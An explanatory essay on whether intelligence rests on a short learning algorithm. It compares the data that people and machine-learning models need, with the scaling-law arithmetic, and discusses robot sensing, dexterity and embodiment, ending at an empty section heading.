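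Sutton's examples include chess, where researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game lost out to massive search in 1997, and Go, where much the same thing happened twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton also concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks researchers should stop building in ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build only methods that can discover such things.

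This is very close to the claim that a small algorithm fills a brain with complicated content. It directly opposes the idea of building AI from Spelke's core knowledge, since her list of what infants start with includes objects, places and other agents.

Some later evidence fits Sutton's account. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study that found "a strong adherence" to his principles in twenty years of papers from CVPR, a major computer vision conference. The study shows what researchers chose to work on, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of methods. The article also cites work on reinforcement learning in which general techniques for stabilizing training helped more than techniques specific to that field.

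The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that AI still relied on human ingenuity. People had designed convolutional networks to avoid having to learn to recognize a cat separately in each part of a picture. They had also collected and labelled the large datasets these networks need. Brooks thought researchers had mostly moved their effort from programming solutions to designing networks and data, and he objected to the growing use of computing power and energy.

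Brooks is right about where much of the effort goes, as the preparation of Olmo 3's text shows. But convolution, his best example of necessary built-in knowledge, has turned out to be partly replaceable by data, and transformers have since replaced it in many systems. Sutton's argument depends on having more computing and more data, which aren't always available. A robot that breaks when it falls, for example, can't practise as much as a chess program can. The economist Brad DeLong, who reprinted Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), asks which kinds of problem its lesson holds for.

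Sutton's examples, language models and systems like Gato together make a strong case that a short learning program can acquire broad abilities when it has enough data and computing power. That removes one argument against a simple brain, which is that abilities as varied as seeing, talking and planning must each need their own built-in machinery. It doesn't show that the brain works this way, because different methods can produce the same abilities.

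Evolution also worked under different constraints from an engineer's. A developer who wants a better model can often buy more processors and collect more text, but an animal has only limited time to learn. If a few kilobytes of DNA can save an animal a month of dangerous practice, natural selection would tend to keep them, even though a programmer with a large enough computer might leave out the equivalent code.

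## How much data people and machines need

Sample efficiency is the ability to learn well from little data. By most counts, people have far more of it than language models do, and there are two obvious explanations. The brain may run a better learning algorithm than any engineers have found, in which case AI still lacks the most important part of the small program. Or people may start with a better prior, like the evolved networks of Midler and Vazquez, and engineers may already have an adequate learning rule.

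### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes a simple estimate of how much more language AI models train on than a person takes in. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 210 million words over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day. He puts the training text of the leading language models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens would be about 50,000 times the person's total and 200 trillion would be about a million times, so his phrase "close to a million fold" describes the top of the range.

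The estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would eliminate the gap between people and models. Recordings of children under four by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues suggest that children hear a few million words of adult speech a year. At four million a year, a person would hear 72 million words by 18, and the ratio of a model's data to a person's would be three times as large. The larger version of Olmo 3 was trained on only about 5.4 trillion tokens in its main training, which is still 26,000 times Patel's figure for a person.

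Samuel Knoche took the opposite side the same year in a LessWrong post, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*. He thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. People have usually been learning for years before anyone tests them, while the networks start from nothing. Networks are also small for the amount of data they get. Brains probably learn from replayed and imagined experience as well as new events, and evolution has given them useful priors. Knoche accepts that some real difference in algorithms remains, but he expects fairly familiar methods to close most of it.

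### Counting everything the senses take in

A word count leaves out nearly everything a child sees, hears and touches. How much data this adds depends on where in the nervous system one measures it. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2024 that the human senses gather about 10<sup>9</sup> bits a second, mostly through the light-sensitive cells of the eye. At that rate, an 18-year-old, who has been awake for about 3.8 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, has gathered about 3.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits.

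The retina discards most of this before it reaches the brain. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues measured how much information the output cells of a guinea pig's retina carry, and estimated from this that a human eye sends about 10<sup>7</sup> bits a second. Knoche adds only 20% for the second eye, because the two eyes see much the same scene. The total by age 18 then falls to about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits.

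The largest text collections for open models contain up to 40 trillion tokens. At four characters a token and one bit a character, that is 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits.

| Measure | A person by 18 | 40 trillion tokens of text | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens | 2.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | text, 190,000 times |
| Output of the retinas, in bits | 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | person, 28 times |
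| Input to the senses, in bits | 3.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | person, 2,400 times |

The choice of measure therefore changes the ratio by a factor of more than 400 million. Patel gets another ratio by converting a childhood's sensory input into tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The text collection would then be hundreds of times larger, but he doesn't explain the conversion. Zheng and Meister also estimated that people's behaviour, such as typing, playing games or reciting something memorised, expresses only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, an 18-year-old would have taken in less than 500 megabytes.

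Raw bits are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Someone who looks at a computer screen for an hour sees almost the same picture throughout, as the essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. The retinal figure doesn't adjust for a scene that stays the same for minutes, although the text figure does adjust for letters being partly predictable. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison should also count the pictures the leading models train on.

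### Learning without sight or hearing

We can test whether human intelligence comes from the sheer volume of sensory data, without converting sights into bits, by looking at people who are missing a sense. If it did, people born blind should be much less intelligent than sighted people, and Patel, Gwern and Byrnes all point out that they aren't. None of the three cites a study, but some research supports them. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman reported in 1985 that blind children learn language much as sighted children do, and even use words such as "look" and "see" sensibly. Jeffery Braden's 1994 review of research on deaf people found that their average score on non-verbal intelligence tests was close to that of hearing people. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later earned a degree from Radcliffe College.

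Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that more than 99% of the information from the senses is visual and more than 99.5% is visual or auditory. If so, a deafblind person would get at most about 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits by age 18, a seventh of the text collection in the table. In that case, the volume of sensory data can't be the whole explanation. Its content may still matter, since a deafblind child can push an object and feel its resistance, which text doesn't allow.

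Patel also argues that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no measurement, and the claim is doubtful for deaf children of deaf parents, who see signing all day. Many deaf children of hearing parents do get very little language in their first years, but they often have lasting difficulties with language as a result, so their experience is hardly evidence that children need far fewer words than they usually get.

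### What people bring to a new task

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to Knoche, Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with the company's driving software switched on. At 30 miles an hour, that is 333 million hours, about 17 million times the teenager's practice. But a 16-year-old has also spent some 93,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Including those hours lowers the ratio to about 3,600, which is in the range Patel gives. The true ratio may be lower still, since Tesla probably doesn't train on every mile its customers drive.

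Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with a whole fleet's driving. In a comment on Knoche's post, he proposes instead giving any known general-purpose learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours of driving. He thinks no existing algorithm could then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Tesla and its competitor Waymo have done.

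Knoche replied that such a network might be too big for a car's computer. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. Knoche gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. He also accepted that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing.

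A company could run such a learner in a simulator using a whole data centre, so the size of a car's computer wouldn't limit it. Nobody has demonstrated one this way, but companies rarely spend that much money to prove a point about learning, so we can't conclude much from that.

Researchers can test people's prior knowledge more directly by redrawing a video game to remove familiar cues. Rachit Dubey and colleagues did this in 2018 with a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and takes a key to a door. In some versions they replaced the pictures with meaningless textures, so that a ladder no longer looked like something to climb. In others they made it hard to tell objects from the background. People finished the original in about two minutes but took more than 20 with the most confusing versions. Hiding what the objects meant made little difference to a reinforcement-learning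 program, which had no prior knowledge of them.

That tenfold slowdown must have come from priors the players could no longer use, because their brains still ran the same learning algorithm. Even so, they needed only 20 minutes, much less than the program did. They still knew that a game has a goal and that pressing a key usually moves something on the screen, so the experiment can't show whether the remaining gap between the players and the program comes from knowledge or from a better way of learning.

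Pedro Tsividis and colleagues tried adding knowledge instead. Their 2021 program, EMPA, starts with the assumptions that the world contains objects and agents, that objects can block or destroy one another, and that agents have goals. It looks for rules that explain what has happened so far, then plans by simulating what would happen next under those rules. Across 90 simple video games, it learned about as quickly as people did. But the designers also gave it a list of the objects on the screen, which a person has to work out from the picture. EMPA searches for rules rather than adjusting a network's parameters, so it differs from ordinary deep learning in its algorithm as well as its prior. One of Knoche's readers took the result as evidence that priors explain why people learn quickly, and another objected that it shows nothing about deep learning.

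Networks can also acquire a useful prior through training. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) contrasts ordinary networks, which learn slowly but can learn almost anything, with networks that have already been trained on many related tasks. The latter can learn a new task from few examples, but only if it is of the same kind. A question posted on LessWrong, *How does the human brain compare to deep learning on sample efficiency*, suggests a similar account of people, in which evolution did most of the learning and what a person learns in a lifetime is more like a final adjustment. Evolution can't have supplied a finished set of connections, because the genome is far too small to hold one.

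Patel argues that language models don't learn new skills quickly even after their main training, when they already know a great deal. If he is right, priors are not the whole explanation. For each skill they want a model to have, AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. A model may also attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

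Knoche describes cases where models learn quickly, such as picking up an unfamiliar notation from a single example or using a software library correctly after reading its instructions once. But this learning happens in the network's temporary activity and disappears when the conversation ends, while a person who has learned a notation still knows it a week later. The experts' examples have to change the network's parameters, and the gap between people and models is still large for that kind of learning. Part of the gap must also come from a higher standard, because developers want one model that works reliably for millions of users, while a student only has to become competent.

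### Practice without new data

A learner can need less data if it does more computation with the data it has. Knoche thinks the brain does this by learning a world model, which predicts what will follow from each possible action, and then practising on events that the model simulates. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap used this method in Dreamer 4 (2025), a program that plays the video game *Minecraft*. It learned from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing and then practised only in its own simulation. When the researchers tested it in the real game, it managed to collect diamonds, which takes a long series of steps. Earlier programs that imitated human players did much worse with a hundred times as much data.

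Another program of this kind, EfficientZero V2 (2024), learned 26 Atari games with about two hours of play on each. Its median score was 1.29 times that of a human tester, but it beat the tester on only 15 of the 26 games. In the detective game *Private Eye*, it scored 100 points, while the tester scored about 70,000. People did better mainly in games that require long exploration before any reward, which Knoche attributes to what people already know about the kinds of places and objects in these games.

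Similar tricks work for text. Training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on an equal amount of new text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to write new documents on the themes of old ones and added its output to the training text. This gave up to 60% of the improvement they got from 20 times as much real text.

Byrnes considers these tricks useful to developers but mostly irrelevant to a comparison with people. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, and if a later version could simulate nearly all of them internally, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million figure an important fact about how it learns. He also argues that people replaying a memory usually pay no attention to their surroundings, so replay replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

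His last point overlooks sleep. When rats rest or sleep, cells in the hippocampus repeat the sequences in which they fired during a recent journey, up to about twenty times faster. If a person did this without a break for eight hours a night, it would add 160 hours of experience to every 16 waking hours. That would be a tenfold increase, and the real figure must be much smaller because replay comes in short bursts. Replay at this speed could explain a small part of Patel's ratio but not most of it. (One reader asked Byrnes whether the brain might run unconscious simulations far faster than real events. He didn't find this plausible.)

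Training on artificial data can help a network learn from real data. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a network on simulated grids of cells before they showed it any text. Each grid changed according to its own randomly chosen rule, so the network had to work out the rule to predict the next pattern. After 160 million tokens of this, it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network without the preparation. It also did better than a network first trained on ten times as many tokens of web pages. The gain is small compared with the gap in data between people and machines, which is a factor of many thousands, but a fairly short program generated the data that produced it. A genome could provide similar preparation through patterns of activity before birth, such as the waves in the retina.

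### Whether size explains the gap

Large networks need less data than small ones to reach the same performance, and the brain is larger than any network so far. Knoche gives it about 150 trillion synapses, some 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest language models. He thinks this may account for a good part of people's sample efficiency. Patel argues that it can't, on the basis of a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

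*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the model's loss, *N* its number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. Hoffmann and colleagues trained hundreds of models and estimated that *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The saving from unlimited parameters follows in four steps:

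1. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. For a fixed amount of it, the loss is lowest when α*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β*B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>.
2. The parameter term *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> is then 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>. Together they come to 1.82 times the data term.
3. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term falls to zero. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old value without making the loss any worse.
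4. Since *D* has the exponent 0.28, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of 1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>, which is about 8.5.

This agrees with Patel's figure of about ten. With Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues' later corrections to the constants, the factor is about seven. Patel's ratios run from thousands to a million, so he concludes that people must follow a different curve from today's models.

The factor of 8.5 applies only when the computing power used for training is divided optimally between model size and data. Developers often train smaller models for much longer because they are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, a network of unlimited size could reach the same loss with about 270 billion tokens, 55 times fewer. Knoche is therefore right that networks are small for their data, and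 this makes a real difference, but 270 billion tokens is still nearly 1,300 times the number of words in Patel's childhood.

The formula may not apply to brains. In *Scaling Hypothesis 2*, a discussion of his essay on LessWrong, Gwern argues that it describes only how one type of network behaves when developers want to save computing power. The formula was derived from models that had at most 16 billion parameters and were mostly trained on each piece of text once. Different training methods can change the constants, so he thinks the formula gives at best a loose minimum for how efficient networks could become.

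Small experiments provide some evidence for this. Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) set no limit on computing power but used only 200 million tokens, about as many as the words in Patel's childhood. They repeated the text many times, used much stronger regularisation than usual and averaged the predictions of several networks. Standard training would need about five times as much text to reach the same loss. *March 2026 News* (2026), Gwern's newsletter, reports that similar methods cut the data needed by a factor of 5.5 in a public competition, NanoGPT Slowrun. We can't simply multiply these factors by the 8.5 from unlimited parameters, because averaging several networks is itself a way of adding parameters. Gwern's critics in the discussion reply that even a tenfold cut leaves most of the gap.

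Another problem is that the formula predicts loss, and nobody knows what loss corresponds to human understanding. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people at guessing the next token and found them worse than even fairly small language models. By this measure people are poor learners, although they understand much more than those models did. So we can't work out how much text a network would need to reach human understanding from how much it needs to reach a certain loss.

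### Training on a child's share

Some researchers avoid these extrapolations by training networks on roughly the language a child gets. In the BabyLM Challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues started in 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of 13. Much of the text is transcribed speech, subtitles and children's stories. One of the main tests checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair than to the ungrammatical one.

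The best model of 2023 did slightly better on this test than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on about two trillion tokens. It did less well on tasks that required understanding a text. It had also gone through its 100 million words hundreds of times, which no child does. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computation generally did better, and for 2025 they limited training to ten passes through the text.

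Two of the results bear on popular explanations of human learning. In 2023 many teams presented the text in order of difficulty, as a school would, and mostly gained very little. In 2024 the organisers allowed teams to add pictures to the text, but none of those entries beat the organisers' baseline models, so current methods, at least, don't gain much from a second kind of input. BabyLM shows that a network without an inborn grammar can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but not that it can learn the rest of what a 13-year-old knows.

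In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a head camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with 37,500 things that people said to the child. When they gave the network one of 22 common words and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time. Guessing would have scored 25%, and a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet scored 67%.

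Emin Orhan and Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of video from a single child, without any words. On average, their best networks did about 70% as well at visual tasks as a strong network trained on a standard collection of photographs. In 2024, Bria Long and colleagues released 493 hours of infant video from many children. Networks learned more as the amount of video increased, but they still did worse than networks trained on photographs people had selected.

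These networks had much less experience than the child did. Their 200 hours of data is about 2% of the more than 8,000 hours a two-year-old has been awake, and they couldn't choose where to look or pick anything up. Their partial success is evidence that ordinary learning algorithms can learn a child's first words and categories from a child's data. It is much weaker evidence about the reasoning and planning that older children learn.

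### Gwern's alternative

Gwern rejects most of the usual explanations. He argues that children don't seem to choose especially informative experiences, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times. Neuroscientists have proposed many learning rules that neurons could plausibly follow, but none works better in machines than backpropagation. The human brain also looks much like a larger primate brain. He thinks networks learn about as well as brains when both get the same data, as when researchers raise chicks in virtual worlds, so he looks for the difference in how developers train large models.

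Gwern thinks a typical language model is too small for the amount of text it is trained on, and that it learns a large collection of facts and shortcuts that predict the text well but fail on unusual problems. The brain has an enormous number of connections for the little data it gets, and it forgets most of what it sees. He suggests that this combination leads the brain to simpler and more general solutions.

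He bases the idea partly on a phenomenon called grokking. When researchers train a small network on part of an arithmetic table, it may memorise those sums perfectly and get nearly all the others wrong. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes begins to get the others right, because it has learned a method for doing the arithmetic instead of a list of answers. This happens more often under weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training and makes memorised details harder to keep.

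Gwern proposes to look for the same change in a language model, in roughly this way:

1. Build a network with somewhere between 10 trillion and 100 trillion parameters.
2. Train it on only about 100 million carefully chosen words.
3. Repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters.
4. Expect it to do badly for most of its training, because the large adjustments keep throwing it out of solutions that rely on memory.
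5. Test it at the end on difficult problems and on inputs that someone has designed to fool it, since a test of facts would favour an ordinary model.

The proposal would explain why people know much less than language models but make fewer strange mistakes. It might also explain why intelligent animals have long childhoods, since this kind of learning takes many steps in sequence. Gwern calls it speculative, and the evidence comes from small networks doing arithmetic, which is very different from language. One commenter in *Scaling Hypothesis 2* objects that a network can find general solutions without being so large if its developers regularise it properly. Another thinks people's advantage comes mostly from compact priors, which evolution can encode in few bits and which set up the right kind of structure early on.

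Small-brained animals that learn quickly are also evidence against size as a general explanation. A honeybee has about a million neurons, but it can learn in a few visits which colour of flower holds nectar. This speed could come from a prior that connects colours with food, but not from a surplus of connections.

Byrnes admits that the view of the brain as an enormous language model is consistent, but he doesn't believe it. He points out that people keep learning throughout life and plan with a model of the world, and that the local circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He expects researchers to discover a new and better kind of algorithm.

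If Gwern is right, engineers already have nearly all of the learning algorithm, and his proposed changes would add only a few numbers to its description, although the network would be very expensive to build. If Byrnes is right, the missing algorithm might also be short, but nobody can write it down yet.

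## Sensors, muscles and the body

The brain gets its data through sensors and acts through muscles, whatever algorithm it runs. On one view of intelligence, the program is compact, and the eyes, hands and rest of the body are the hard parts of a person to copy. Different writers have defended different halves of this view. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell expects the brain's inborn prior to be tiny compared with what it learns. Schmidhuber has long argued that one very simple principle, a search for new effects that are easy to learn, drives both an infant's play and a physicist's research.

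Goertzel argued for the other half in *Inorganic Macrocell Bots*, a 2011 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He pointed out that nearly every part of the human body both senses and acts, while a robot is mostly inert material with a few sensors and motors attached. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to holding both halves. In *Mind Children* (1988), he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older abilities to perceive and move support it.

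Calling sensors and muscles "hard to copy" could mean that engineers can't build good enough versions, that a machine can't easily learn to control them, or that a mind without them wouldn't become intelligent. Only the last is a claim about intelligence itself.

### Eyes and hands as devices

The retina processes visual signals as well as detecting light. Its layers of neurons pick out contrast, adjust for brightness, and compress the signals from more than a hundred million light-sensitive cells to fit about a million output fibres. Some output neurons respond only to movement in one direction. The cells that work in dim light can detect a single photon, yet the eye also works in full sunlight.

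An engineer only has to match what the retina does, not how it does it. In 1998 Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's processing with about a billion instructions a second, far fewer than a modern phone can run. Byrnes makes the general point in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, using a group of about thirty neurons that drives stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. After decades of work, researchers still can't fully explain how these neurons produce a steady rhythm, but Byrnes says he could program such a rhythm in one line of Python.

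The hand is much harder to match. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), cites an estimate that the hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Other sensors measure how far each muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

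The hand's materials also help. Soft fingertips mould around an object, so a grip can be slightly off and still hold. Muscles and tendons give a little under force, which protects the hand and whatever it bumps into. Skin heals, and it thickens where it gets the most use, whereas a robot's rubber and gears wear down until somebody replaces them.

Most robots in industry still have either suction cups or a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. He also thinks humanoid robots need better touch sensing than any laboratory has built. That may be too pessimistic for a single fingertip. In 2024 Meta announced an artificial fingertip called Digit 360, which uses an internal camera to record how its soft surface deforms. Meta says it has over eight million sensing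 points and can detect the weight of a tenth of a gram. Covering a whole hand with such sensors and keeping them working through months of hard use is a bigger problem.

Robot bodies have also been expensive. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that machines that move real loads can't keep shrinking as computer chips have. Brooks guesses that they are about four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four. But prices can fall for other reasons. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025) that each robot arm cost him $30,000 when he started his Berkeley laboratory and now costs his company about $3,000. He credits larger production runs, better engineering and better software. A factory arm that repeats one movement blindly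 has to be very precise, but a robot that can see and correct its mistakes can use cheaper parts.

### What a person can do through a robot

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, helps show whether a robot's body or its software is holding it back. If a person can quickly learn to do a task through the robot, its sensors and motors are good enough for that task, and the robot lacks the software to control them. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says that a person can learn to operate almost any humanoid or robot arm within hours. He concludes that robots would already do much of the world's physical work if AI didn't learn so inefficiently.

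A Stanford project supports him. In 2024 Zipeng Fu, Tony Zhao and Chelsea Finn described Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms and simple grippers that cost about $32,000. A person at the controls could cook with it, and newcomers came close to an expert's speed after about five attempts at a task. The researchers then trained networks on recordings of people operating the robot. Under the networks' control, the robot wiped up spilt wine about 95% of the time but cooked a shrimp in only about 40% of its attempts. Its arms and cameras were the same whether a person or a network controlled it. Levine had already contrasted what robots can physically do with what they can do on their own in Fridman's interview *Sergey Levine* (2020).

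It is harder to draw conclusions when the person fails, because the robot may lack a sensor the task needs, or the controls may not pass on what its sensors detect. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden that show how much a missing sense can matter. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, then fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long. Her brain and muscles were the same, so the loss of touch must have caused the difference.

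Still, she lit the match, even though she had had no time to practise without touch. With practice, people can make up for much of the sensation they lack. For more than twenty years, da Vinci surgical robots gave surgeons almost no sense of force, so they learned to judge how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. Ian Waterman, an Englishman who lost his sense of touch and limb position below the neck at 19, taught himself to walk again by watching his legs. He had to concentrate constantly and could fall if the lights went out. Touch makes skilled movement much easier, but a very good controller can do a lot with poor sensors.

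### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which is hard for people but was possible for computers in the 1950s. People can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph, but software couldn't match them until the 2010s.

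Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old and still crude. People find seeing easy because evolution has refined it, and arithmetic hard because they do it with a brain that evolved for other things. *Ripples and Puddles* compares calculation in the human brain to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which appear only when the water is calm. It compares a computer to a shallow pan, which is better suited to ripples.

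Erdil thinks that age alone can't explain the paradox, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that a skill must have been very valuable to survival for most of the time it existed, so that natural selection strongly favored improvements in it. Communicating well would have helped an animal little if others of its species communicated badly. He also argues that the paradox is surprising because people judge a task's difficulty by how much the best performers exceed the average, and long selection leaves everyone about equally good at seeing and walking.

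A commenter on Byrnes's post takes this reasoning further and suggests that a rat's mind is probably harder to build than what a human mind adds to it, because a rat has hundreds or thousands of inborn survival behaviours. *How hard is implementing intelligence?* (2018) makes a similar guess, that an ape's understanding of physical objects might be the hardest part of general AI and that abstract reasoning might be a simple extension of it. Byrnes disagrees with the commenter because he thinks that a rat's cortex performs much the same computation as a person's, so the rat already has the general learner, and that engineers can ignore most of its survival behaviours.

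Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of experience, but evolution could pass on only as much of it as the DNA can hold, which limits how much evolution can explain. Software came to recognise cats roughly by using a general learning algorithm on labelled photographs, which shouldn't have worked if perception needed a very long inherited program. A lack of suitable data probably explains part of the paradox. The internet is full of text and pictures, but in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, researchers from Physical Intelligence point out that it has no ready-made record of robots' actions, so the company has to create its own.

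### Whether robots can learn dexterity by watching

Companies such as Tesla and Figure have tried to avoid this shortage by training humanoid robots on videos of people at work. Brooks thinks this will fail. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Neural networks succeeded with speech, pictures and text because engineers had first put the data into a suitable form, such as a chart of pitches for speech.
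2. Engineers had those forms because people had already developed ways to record and transmit sounds, pictures and words.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch.
4. Skilled use of the hands depends on touch, so videos of hands leave out information that a robot needs.

The first step in Brooks's argument is weaker than it looks, because some networks now learn speech from the raw sound wave, and transformers can work without convolution. But his other steps don't depend on the first, because a network can't learn from a signal that its data doesn't contain. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, a roboticist, who estimates that robots trained on human demonstrations are precise to within about one to three centimetres. That is precise enough for folding towels, which also doesn't require much force or separate control of each finger.

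Brooks prefers experiments that record more than pictures. In one from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a person wears a robot hand about ten centimetres from their own. Their finger movements drive the robot's fingers, and they feel some of the resistance at its joints. Sensors record what the robot hand touches.

He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Many learn a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Physical Intelligence's models do some planning. As Levine describes it, each one starts as a model already trained on text and pictures, which gives it general knowledge about objects. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", and it can write itself an intermediate step, such as picking up a sponge. An extra part of the network then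 turns this into smooth arm movements.

When Levine spoke to Patel in 2025, the model had a couple of billion parameters and a memory of only about one second. It still handled some situations nobody had planned for. When a robot folding laundry accidentally picked up two T-shirts, it threw the second one back in the bin, and it did the same each time the researchers repeated the situation.

The company's next major model, π*0.6, came out in November 2025 and learned from practice and human corrections as well as demonstrations. The company reported success rates above 90% for making espresso, assembling boxes and folding simple clothes, with lower rates for more varied laundry. One robot made coffee for 13 hours. In the Sequoia interview, the researchers describe such robots as "starting to become deployable". A 90% success rate would still mean one failed drink in ten, which would be poor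 for a café worker.

Holson had proposed a more demanding test of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, and Brooks used it to show how far robots were from human skill. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence trained its robots, which had two-fingered grippers, on several of these tasks, including turning a key in a lock and washing a greasy pan. The robots succeeded in about half of their attempts. The company didn't try to turn a shirt the right way out, because the gripper was too wide to fit up a sleeve. That was a hardware limit, but most of the failures at tasks the robots sometimes completed were failures of control.

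Figure, one of the companies Brooks criticises, has since put touch sensors in its robot's fingertips and cameras in its palms. In January 2026 it released a video of the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for about four minutes without human control, and others of it picking out single pills and pushing a syringe. Figure chose which videos to release, so they don't show how often the robot succeeds. Its decision to add touch sensors is some evidence for Brooks's view that video isn't enough.

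Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. In 2025, Levine's median estimate for a robot that can run a household by itself was five years. They are partly forecasting different things, because Levine doesn't expect one machine with a human body to do every job. He thinks a robot is more like a car or a bulldozer, and wants to find the simplest hardware that is good enough for each task. He told Patel that current AI systems "are not pushing the hardware to the limit."

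### Growing up with little movement

Brooks and Levine can both make their arguments without claiming that a mind must have hands to be intelligent. People who have never had full use of their limbs are a good test of that claim. Children with spinal muscular atrophy are a better test than those with cerebral palsy, because the disease mainly kills the nerve cells that drive the muscles, while the injury that causes cerebral palsy often damages other parts of the brain as well as those that control movement. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues gave a reasoning test to 96 children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy, many of whom had never walked. Their average IQ was about 110, compared with 107 for their healthy siblings and 104 for other healthy children.

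Some psychologists have argued that people understand an action by simulating it with the parts of the brain that would perform it. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in 2016 with five people born with missing or very short arms. These five recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm movements as well as anyone else. A person can therefore understand reaching and grasping without having done either in the usual way.

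These people still had bodies. They could see, hear, move their eyes and ask others to fetch things, so they could act and observe the results. The same is true of blind or deaf people, who lack a sense but not general intelligence. None of this evidence shows how a child would develop with no way to affect anything.

An experiment with kittens suggests that such a child would miss something. In a study published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten walked around, and a system of bars carried the other through the same movements in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop. The carried kittens did not, but they caught up after about two days of moving freely. The kittens learned to use their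 eyes to guide their bodies by moving themselves, and this is an important skill but only a small part of intelligence.

### Bodies that do part of the control

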